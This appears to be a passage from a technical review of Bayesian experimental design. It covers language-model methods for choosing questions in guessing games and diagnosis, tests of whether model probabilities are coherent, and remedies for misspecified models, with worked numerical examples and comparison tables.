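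The same mistake can affect the decision whether to ask anything at all. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, discuss INTENT-SIM, a method meant to detect requests that need clarifying. INTENT-SIM simulates the user's possible meanings and measures the total entropy of the resulting answers, so a request for an obscure person's birthday would score highly even though its meaning is clear. They recommend subtracting the entropy that would remain after a clarification.

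### Two ways to build the joint model

Calculating expected information gain requires a joint distribution over hypotheses and answers, which a language model can provide in two ways. In the *prior–likelihood* construction, the program takes a hypothesis and uses the model to estimate the probability of each answer. In the *data–estimation* construction, it uses the model to predict the answer first and then to generate a hypothesis that fits. Both constructions would give the same joint distribution in a single probability model, but they generally give different ones in a language model.

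Choudhury and colleagues use the prior–likelihood construction because it requires entropies over only a few possible answers. The data–estimation construction requires the entropy of the language model's belief over every possible target, which they find unreliable. In one game they drew 200 guesses at a famous person, which clustered on a few names such as Vincent van Gogh.

Another defect of the data–estimation construction is that its current belief about the target is an average over the simulated answers, so this belief changes with the question being considered. Minimising expected posterior entropy can therefore select a different question from maximising the gain.

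### Results on guessing games and film preferences

Choudhury and colleagues tested six language models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things, with a second copy of the model or a different model giving the answers. The questioner knew the category but not the list of targets. These are the success rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o, in per cent, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points:

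| How the program chooses questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the next question directly | 45 | 45 | 34 |
| The model reasons first, then writes a question | 62 | 63 | 49 |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 83 | 63 | 40 |
| Highest answer entropy | 88 | 64 | 49 |
| The model judges which candidate is most informative | 70 | 50 | 42 |
| Information gain, data–estimation construction | 70 | 55 | 26 |
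| Information gain, without deleting hypotheses | 25 | 52 | 19 |
| BED-LLM | 93 | 86 | 64 |

BED-LLM had the highest success rate in all 18 combinations of model and category, and beat direct prompting by 37.4 percentage points on average. All six models date from 2024, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to the much stronger models of late 2026. The method is also slower than direct prompting. With one of the larger models, the 100 animal games took about two and a half hours instead of 26 minutes.

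In a second test, the target was a paragraph describing someone's taste in films. The program asked five multiple-choice questions and then recommended ten films. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting or answer entropy, but by less than in the guessing games. A language model played each of the 200 users and rated the films, so the test does not show how well the method works with real people.

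### Discarding hypotheses or reweighting them

BED-LLM's deletion rule only roughly approximates Bayes' rule. If the answer to "Does it live in water?" is yes, the program deletes the bat and gives the otter, the penguin and the trout a probability of a third each. Bayes' rule would give the trout a half and the others a quarter each. The difference grows over a game. If one hypothesis gives each of five answers a probability of 0.3 and another gives each a probability of 0.9, both survive with the same weight, although Bayes' rule would divide the first one's weight relative to the second by 243.

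Arnould, Aziz and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' rule instead in *CA-BED*. Their program prompts the language model for numerical likelihoods, moves them partway towards a uniform value in case they are wrong, and reweights every hypothesis. It also looks two turns ahead and stops when one hypothesis reaches a probability of 0.8. They compared it with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that eliminates hypotheses after a single contrary answer, on twenty questions with 111 possible targets and a murder mystery with five suspects.

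| Method | Twenty questions (% solved) | Murder mystery (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 57.7 | 27.6 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 60.4 | 29.0 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts with softened likelihoods | 90.1 | 33.0 |
| CA-BED with yes-or-no questions | 82.9 | 46.0 |

Softening the likelihoods accounts for all the improvement in twenty questions, where one misleading answer can otherwise eliminate the right target. It also lengthens the games from an average of 7.2 questions to 12.8. In the murder mystery, where evidence is more ambiguous, full reweighting helps more.

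### Training a model to ask good questions

Training can move the calculation to before the game, as with other design policies. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, July 2026) does this with a method called ASIG. At each stage of a practice game, the language model writes eight different questions. The program rewards each question for its expected information gain, calculated as in BED-LLM, and for leading to a correct guess within three turns. Reinforcement learning then makes the better questions in the group more likely.

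They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on categories that were not in the training data. The table shows the percentage of games won:

| Model and category | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| 7 billion, plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion, animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
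| 14 billion, plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

ASIG is 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM because the trained model writes a question directly. Hartmann and colleagues did not test the two rewards separately, so the gains may come partly from learning to guess earlier. On MediQ, a set of simulated medical interviews, accuracy rose by only 0.9 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger.

BED-LLM did much worse here than in its original tests, where a model with 8 billion parameters identified 63% of the same animals. One likely reason is that Hartmann and colleagues count only guesses made within the twenty questions, while Choudhury and colleagues also check the program's best guess after the last question.

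*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) changes the source of the reward. ASIG takes its hypotheses and answer probabilities from the model in training, which may be poor at producing either. Kriz and colleagues instead use a fixed list of 200 animals as hypotheses and have a stronger model, GPT-5, estimate the answers. They train the model's written reasoning as well as its questions. Their version won more games than ASIG and BED-LLM in most categories, and took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM.

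They then trained a version on lists of diseases and tested it on MediQ. Correct diagnoses rose from 86 to 90 out of 95 in dermatology and from 78 to 83 out of 92 in other specialties. These differences are too small to show that the skill transfers.

### Choosing between scientific models

In science, the hypotheses are often equations. Suppose a drug slows an enzyme. It may compete with the molecule the enzyme acts on, or it may attach elsewhere on the enzyme. Each explanation is a *model family*, an equation with unknown parameters such as the strength of the drug. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose families and a numerical program to fit each family's parameters. The program then weights each family by its *evidence*, the probability the family gives to the data after averaging over the prior on its parameters.

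The target is then both the family m and its parameters β. By the chain rule, the expected gain from an experiment has two parts:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = I(y;\, m) + I(y;\, \beta \mid m).$$

Here I is mutual information. The first part is information about which family is right, and the second is information about the parameters within each family.

In a simplified version of the enzyme example, the outcome is either a fast or a slow reaction. The two families are equally likely, and the drug is equally likely to be strong or weak. With little of the molecule present, the reaction is fast 10% of the time if the drug is strong and 90% if it is weak, whichever family is right. With a lot of the molecule present, a competing drug loses its effect, so the reaction is fast 90% of the time at either strength. If the drug attaches elsewhere, the probabilities stay at 10% and 90%.

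| Experiment | About the family (bits) | About the parameters (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little of the molecule | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| A lot of the molecule | 0.147 | 0.266 | 0.412 |

A rule that scored experiments only by their information about the family would run the one with a lot of the molecule, while the joint rule starts with the one that uses little. If the reaction with little of the molecule is slow, the drug is probably strong, and the experiment with a lot of it would then provide 0.42 bits about the family instead of 0.147.

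Yuh and colleagues compared the joint rule with each of its parts and with random experiments on two simulated benchmarks, one on enzymes and one on forces. The joint rule had the lowest final prediction error on both, although the other rules had nearly as low an error on the force problems.

### Incoherent probabilities

All these methods treat some of a language model's outputs as probabilities, which is reasonable only if those outputs are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested this with forecasts about stock returns. If a model gives a 60% chance that a share will rise and a 50% chance that it won't, someone can sell it two bets, one on each outcome, that each pay £1 if they win. The model pays £1.10 in total and gets back only £1. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit that a bettor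 could guarantee in this way. They found substantial incoherence, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold.

Updating beliefs by adding the answers to the prompt has a similar problem. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible later beliefs equals the present belief. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) notes that earlier experiments showed language models violating this condition. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that the target is a bird, and would move to 60% after a "yes" and 20% after a "no", with the answers equally likely. The later beliefs average 40% instead of 30%. The proof that expected information gain cannot be negative assumes that these two figures match, so it no longer applies.

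BED-LLM avoids part of the problem because equal weights on a list of hypotheses, multiplied by answer probabilities for each hypothesis, always form a valid joint distribution within a turn. It also deletes hypotheses that contradict earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after learning that the target was male, and the program removed both. Without the deletion step, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, so Kriz and colleagues use a stronger model to estimate the answers.

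Yuh and colleagues go further and take no probabilities from the language model. To test this choice, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the same 20 observations and 12 candidate families as the numerical program, in 217 simulated problems. The table shows the average prediction error relative to direct prediction by Claude:

| Who chooses the family | Who fits the parameters | Relative error |
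|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Claude predicts directly) | – | 1 |
| Claude | Claude | 0.61 |
| Claude | Numerical program | 0.37 |
| Numerical program | Numerical program | 0.21 |

The numerical program identified the right family in 85% of cases, compared with 79% for Claude. Claude did better on two of the four benchmarks, with 99% against 97% on one and 90% against 79% on the other.

### When the right answer is not on the list

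The 12 candidates in that test always included the true family, but in practice the list may leave it out. Kriz and colleagues trained one model on a list of 100 mammals and another on a list of 100 varied animals, then told both that the target was an animal. On the mammal list, "Is it a mammal?" has almost no expected information gain, so training never rewards the question that would reveal that the target isn't on the list. The mammal-trained model did worse than an untrained one when the target was not a mammal. It also did worse than the model trained on varied animals when the target was a mammal.

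*Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) proves that this blind spot can be permanent. Suppose one instrument measures an unknown quantity with noise, and every hypothesis predicts that a second instrument will read zero apart from noise. The greedy rule always uses the first instrument, because under every hypothesis the second provides no information about the quantity. If the second instrument would actually read 5, the experimenter never finds out.

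One remedy is to keep adding hypotheses. BED-LLM generates new ones on every turn, so the right answer can be added late in a game. Yuh and colleagues show the language model where the current equations fit badly before it proposes more. In one run, the right family was missing at first, entered the list after nine observations and eventually ranked first. However, the probabilities on the list always add up to 1, so they don't reveal when every candidate is wrong.

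Ma and colleagues therefore test the whole set of hypotheses. Their program proposes a change to the current equations and an experiment whose result those equations would fit poorly. It fixes a rival prediction before seeing each result, then divides the probability that this prediction gave to the data by the highest probability the current equations can give. It revises the equations only when this ratio passes a threshold that limits false alarms. With up to 32 experiments, the program recovered the exact mechanism in 89.5% of 400 simulated systems, against 57.8% for a rule that picks experiments on which the candidates disagree. In another 200 systems, the program could not propose the true mechanism. It reported this in 88% of them and endorsed a wrong model in 5.5%.

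## What happens when the model is wrong

A list of hypotheses that leaves out the right answer is one kind of *misspecified model*, a model that cannot reproduce the real data-generating process for any value of its parameters. Other common causes are an unmeasured variable, a wrong assumption about the noise, and a formula that is too simple. Misspecification is a problem in any statistical analysis, but Rainforth and colleagues explain that it can be especially harmful here because the experimenter uses the model both to choose the data and to interpret them. An error in the model can therefore lead the experimenter to skip the measurements that would reveal it. In the worst cases, an adaptive experiment keeps repeating similar designs and produces poor data.

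As with an incomplete list of hypotheses, the criterion gives no warning, because expected posterior uncertainty covers only the unknowns inside the model.

### Fitting a straight line to a curve

Suppose the true relationship is y = x² for x between −1 and 1, but the experimenter assumes a straight line. As in the earlier line-fitting example, the entropy criterion puts half the readings at x = −1 and half at x = 1. Rainforth and colleagues note that the criterion favours the extremes whatever the prior.

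Let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1, and let the experimenter take 50 readings at each end. The readings average about 1 at both ends, so the fitted line is flat at a height of 1. Its mean squared error over the range is

$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}(1-x^2)^2\,dx = 1 - \frac23 + \frac15 = 0.533.$$

The best possible line is also flat, but it lies at the curve's average height of 1/3 and has an error of 0.089. With standard normal priors on the intercept and slope, the experimenter's posterior implies an error of 0.00013, about 4,000 times smaller than the fitted line's actual error. At x = 0, the posterior mean height is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.01, but the true height is 0.

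Nothing in these data looks wrong, because a straight line can pass through any two averages. The criterion also favours another reading at an end, which would gain 0.014 bits under the assumed model, over a reading at the centre, which would gain 0.007. Yet the centre reading would differ from the model's prediction by about ten standard deviations.

More readings at the ends would only make the experimenter more confident. In *Gibbs optimal design of experiments*, Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree (2023) explain that the posterior under a wrong model still provides coherent inference, but about the parameter values that bring the model closest to the true process in KL divergence. Those values depend on where the experimenter takes the readings, so the design can change the answer, whereas under a correct model it affects only how fast the experimenter learns it. George Box and Norman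 Draper studied the case of a straight line fitted to a quadratic relationship in 1959.

### When a more informative experiment does harm

*On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* argues that when the model is wrong, the designs ranked as most informative can amplify bias and produce confident but incorrect conclusions. Even Blackwell's ordering of experiments, which holds for every decision problem when the model is right, can fail in this case.

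In the medical test example, suppose the doctor tests each patient three times and assumes that the errors are independent. In reality, something about the patient causes each error, so all three results always agree. After three positive results, the doctor calculates a 98.8% chance of the condition, but the correct figure is 50%, the same as after one positive result.

| Tests | Entropy the doctor expects to be left (bits) | Actual average log loss (bits) |
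|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| One | 0.258 | 0.258 |
| Three | 0.078 | 0.701 |

Here, three tests are worse than none, even though they include everything that one test provides and so should be at least as good as one for any purpose.

### Three sources of error

A model's errors matter most at the inputs where people will use it. In the line example, people use the line over the whole range, but the readings come only from the ends. This mismatch is called *covariate shift*, which means that the training inputs follow a different distribution from the inputs in later use, while the relationship between input and outcome stays the same. Any rule that selects its data can cause it.

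Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse what covariate shift does to a misspecified model. Let f\* be the true function, f̄ the best function in the model family, and f̂ the function fitted to the data. Averaged over the inputs in later use, the squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f^*)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - \bar f)^2\big] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big].$$

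They call the first term the *misspecification bias*, which no data can reduce. The second is the *estimation bias*, the distance between the fitted function and the best one available. The third, *error (de-)amplification*, is an interaction between the two errors. For the flat line at 1, the three terms are 0.089, 0.444 and 0, so most of the error comes from the choice of readings.

The interaction term can raise or lower the squared error at a single input. For example, the best function might be 1 unit too high there. If the fitted function is another unit higher, the interaction term adds 2 and the squared error is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. If it is a unit lower than the best function, the term subtracts 2 and the squared error is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Lower error than the best function at one input must be offset by higher error at others, because no function in the family has a lower average error.

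### Spreading out some of the readings

The simplest remedy is to take some of the readings at points drawn from the distribution the model will later be used on. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of doing this in the line example when there are many readings and little noise. "Spread evenly" means across the whole range, and the remaining readings stay at the ends.

| Share of readings spread evenly | Height of fitted line | Mean squared error if the truth is x² | Variance of the slope if the truth is a line (ends only = 1) |
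|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.533 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.449 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| All | 0.33 | 0.089 | 3 |

Spreading 10% of the readings barely improves the fitted line, but a reading near the centre would lie about nine standard deviations below it, so anyone who checked the fit would discover the curve. A few spread-out readings can therefore test the model with little loss of precision. Getting a good line without changing the model would require spreading many more readings, which would triple the slope's variance if the truth is a line after all.

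Tang and colleagues automate this compromise. Their first rule, called R-I for "representative and informative", multiplies a design's expected information gain by

$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{\text{mismatch after adding the design}}{\text{mismatch now}}.$$

The mismatch is a standard measure of the distance between the designs chosen so far and the inputs on which the model will later be used. With λ = 0, the rule is the ordinary greedy rule. With λ = 1, a design that leaves the mismatch unchanged scores zero, and one that cuts it by a fifth scores a fifth of its information gain.

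The second rule, R-IDeA, adds a factor for "de-amplifying" designs. It favours taking readings where the misspecification error and the estimation error have the same sign, so that the new data correct the fit where the two errors add up. Because the true function and the best function are unknown, the program trains a stand-in for the best function, which must fit the data while staying some distance from the current fit. The factor is larger where the current fit and the stand-in are further apart.

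This step has a gap. A large distance between the fitted function and the best one doesn't guarantee that their errors have the same sign, although Tang and colleagues state a theorem that a large enough distance does. If the best function is 0.1 too low at some input and the fitted function is 10 too high, the functions are far apart but their errors have opposite signs. The extra factor is better understood as a preference for inputs where two plausible fits disagree.

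### How the rules performed

Tang and colleagues compared both rules with the ordinary greedy rule and with random designs drawn from the distribution of later use. They used three simulated problems with deliberately wrong models:

- **A curve fitted with a line.** The program took ten readings of a quadratic function for x between −4 and 4. R-I had a lower prediction error than the greedy rule and random designs, and R-IDeA had the lowest.
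- **Two hidden sources.** The program took 30 readings of signal strength. The real sources were 0.4 times as strong as the model assumed, and the background signal was four times as strong. R-IDeA had the lowest error, although its readings were the least representative. The error of the greedy rule rose slightly as the data accumulated.
- **A drug in the blood.** The program chose ten sampling times over 24 hours. The fitted model had two absorption pathways, but the simulated body had one. R-IDeA again had the lowest error and the least representative readings.

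The last two results show that matching the inputs of later use is not the only way to reduce the error, but they do not establish that de-amplification is the reason. In the first problem the interaction term is zero whichever designs the program picks, because the error of the best line is uncorrelated with every other line. R-IDeA's advantage there must come from a lower estimation bias.

The rankings also depend on λ and on a second setting, τ, the distance beyond which the extra factor starts to favour a design. R-IDeA did worse than random designs on the drug problem with λ = 0.25 and on the source problem with λ = 1. The best τ was 0.5 on the first problem but 10 on the drug problem with λ = 1. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings to future work, and in a real experiment nobody could tune them against the truth. When the curve-fitting model was correct, all the methods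 ended with similar errors.

Their guarantee is too loose to settle the matter. It bounds the error by a sum of terms multiplied by the largest ratio between how often an input occurs in later use and how often it occurs in the training data. This ratio is infinite if the readings come only from the ends, and at most 10 if the experimenter spreads a tenth of them evenly across the range. But with ten readings, outcomes between −1 and 1, a hundred candidate functions and 95% confidence, one term of the sum is at least 32, although the squared error cannot exceed 4.

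### Designing under a second model

Tang and colleagues list eight papers from 2022 to 2025 that deal with misspecification in experimental design, including one by Forster, Ivanova and Rainforth on improving robustness. Several of the proposals use one model to analyse the data and another to predict them.

Overstall and McGree (2019), in *Bayesian decision-theoretic design of experiments under an alternative model*, use two models. The experimenter simulates outcomes from the *designer model*, analyses each with the *fitted model*, and picks the design with the lowest average loss. The designer model can be more realistic than the fitted model because nobody has to fit it to the data or interpret its parameters.

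With two models, expected posterior uncertainty no longer equals expected loss. Posterior variance equals squared error on average only if the truth is drawn from the model that produced the posterior. Otherwise the squared error also includes bias, as with the flat line at 1. An experimenter who minimises posterior variance under a designer model ignores that bias.

Overstall and McGree estimated two constants of an enzyme reaction from readings at 20 concentrations. They chose the concentrations using a model that added a smooth random departure to the standard equation. Minimising squared error under this model spread the concentrations out more than the usual design does. The new design was 80% as efficient as the usual one if the standard equation was exactly right, and the usual design was 86% as efficient as the new one if it was not. In this problem, protecting against a wrong equation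 lost about as much efficiency as it gained.

The figures are much more extreme in another example, which fits a quadratic surface with ten coefficients to 16 runs. The designer model gives every distinct combination of settings its own average outcome. The best design under the designer model is 85% efficient if the quadratic surface is right, while the standard design is only 7% efficient under the designer model.

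The 7% depends on an assumption about how far the surface might be wrong. Overstall and McGree let the true averages vary 16 times as much as the noise in a single reading. If the averages varied only as much as the noise, Overstall and McGree's formula would give the standard design an efficiency of up to 59%. The winning design also uses only ten distinct combinations, which a surface with ten coefficients can fit exactly. It therefore can't reveal that the surface is wrong, just as readings at only two points can't show that a straight line is wrong. The two models share no parameters in this example, so the criterion measures only the width of the fitted posterior. Visible misfit would widen that posterior, so the criterion favours designs that can't reveal misfit.

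Huan and colleagues object more broadly that remedies relying on a better model are at best a partial solution, because someone has to be able to build that model. A designer model that is also a straight line would still put the readings at the ends.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

*Gibbs optimal design*, the method of Overstall, Holloway-Brown and McGree, goes further and does without a likelihood in the analysis. The experimenter chooses a loss ℓ that measures how badly a parameter value fits the data, such as the sum of squared errors, and updates the prior with

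$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\, \exp\big[-w\,\ell(\theta; y, \xi)\big].$$

Ordinary Bayesian updating is the special case in which the loss is the negative log likelihood and w = 1. The weight w controls how fast the data override the prior. A w close to zero keeps the belief near the prior, and a very large w concentrates it on the best-fitting value.

The method still requires a distribution for simulating outcomes, which brings back the problem of the designer model. The experimenter must also choose w, and there is no agreed way to do so. Options include matching the spread of the belief to that of a classical estimate and treating w as another unknown with its own prior.

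Changing the loss does not correct a bad choice of inputs. The method learns the parameters that minimise the expected loss for the readings taken. If all the readings are at the ends, the least-squares line is still flat at 1.

*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses the same kind of update to define a *Gibbs expected information gain*, which is meant to be robust to outliers and wrong assumptions about the noise.

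### Preparing for the worst case

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* criticises the Gibbs methods as ad hoc and treats the problem as a game. The experimenter picks a design, and an imaginary opponent then picks the true process, from all those within a fixed KL divergence of the assumed model, to make the information gain as small as possible. The experimenter wants the design for which this minimum is highest.

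The solution has a simple form. The experimenter raises the likelihood to a power α between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid y, \xi) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta, \xi)^{\alpha}.$$

A lower α gives the data less weight. For the three medical tests with shared errors, α = 1/3 is correct because it makes three identical results count as one, so three positive results give a 50% chance of the condition. If the errors were independent, the same α would discard two-thirds of the evidence. The experimenter must choose α before seeing any data. As α approaches zero, the calculated gain of every design also approaches zero.

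Worst-case design of this kind still places the measurements for a straight line at the two ends. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, reducing α has the same effect as increasing the noise variance to σ²/α, which does not change the best positions. The opponent can distort the assumed model in any way within the budget, so the calculation does not single out the centre as a place where the line might fail.

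An earlier proposal, *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, considers only changes to the prior. That helps when the experimenter is unsure of the prior, but a model that allows only straight lines will predict a straight line under any prior. Huan and colleagues add that nobody has settled how large the set of nearby models should be, or how its size relates to what the experimenter knows about the model's faults.

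Harikumar, Katt and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty*, apply the worst-case idea to the final decision instead of the model. Suppose a patient's cholesterol reading may be slightly off. Treatment A has a benefit of 10 if the reading is right and 2 if it is off, while treatment B has benefits of 8 and 7. Their method would collect data to find the treatment with the best worst case, which is B, even though B gives 2 units less benefit when the reading is right. In a simulation with three options, the method's decisions held up better under such disturbances than those of five other selection rules. Harikumar and colleagues also prove that the guaranteed benefit cannot exceed the benefit under the expected conditions, and that allowing for larger disturbances can only lower it.

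### Whether any design can avoid a model

Rainforth and colleagues defend the reliance on a model as "arguably unavoidable", because choosing a design means reasoning about data nobody has gathered yet. Rules that seem to need no model also depend on assumptions. For example, an even grid with readings every 0.5 units is a good choice only if the true function varies more slowly than that, because a wave that repeated every 0.5 units would give the same reading at every point.

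Rainforth and colleagues also point out that, in theory, a wrong model at the design stage does not mislead a later Bayesian analysis that uses a correct one. Suppose someone reanalyses the readings from the two ends with a quadratic model, a + bx + cx², and standard normal priors. The data determine b and the sum a + c, but not a and c separately. The posterior for the height at the centre then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. After 100 readings, that is only a modest drop from the prior standard deviation of 1, but the analyst would know that the centre was still uncertain. This no longer holds if the second model is also wrong, and Rainforth and colleagues consider a wrong model just as hard to avoid in the analysis as in the design.

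They advise that simpler heuristics can work better when nobody can build an accurate model. For the curve, spreading the 100 readings evenly would raise the slope's variance from 0.0001 to 0.0003 but cut the actual error by a factor of six. A wrong model can still give the better design when data are scarce and noisy. With ten readings and a noise standard deviation of 3, a least-squares line has a mean squared error of about 1.7 with the readings at the ends and 1.9 with them spread evenly, even though the true relationship is a curve.
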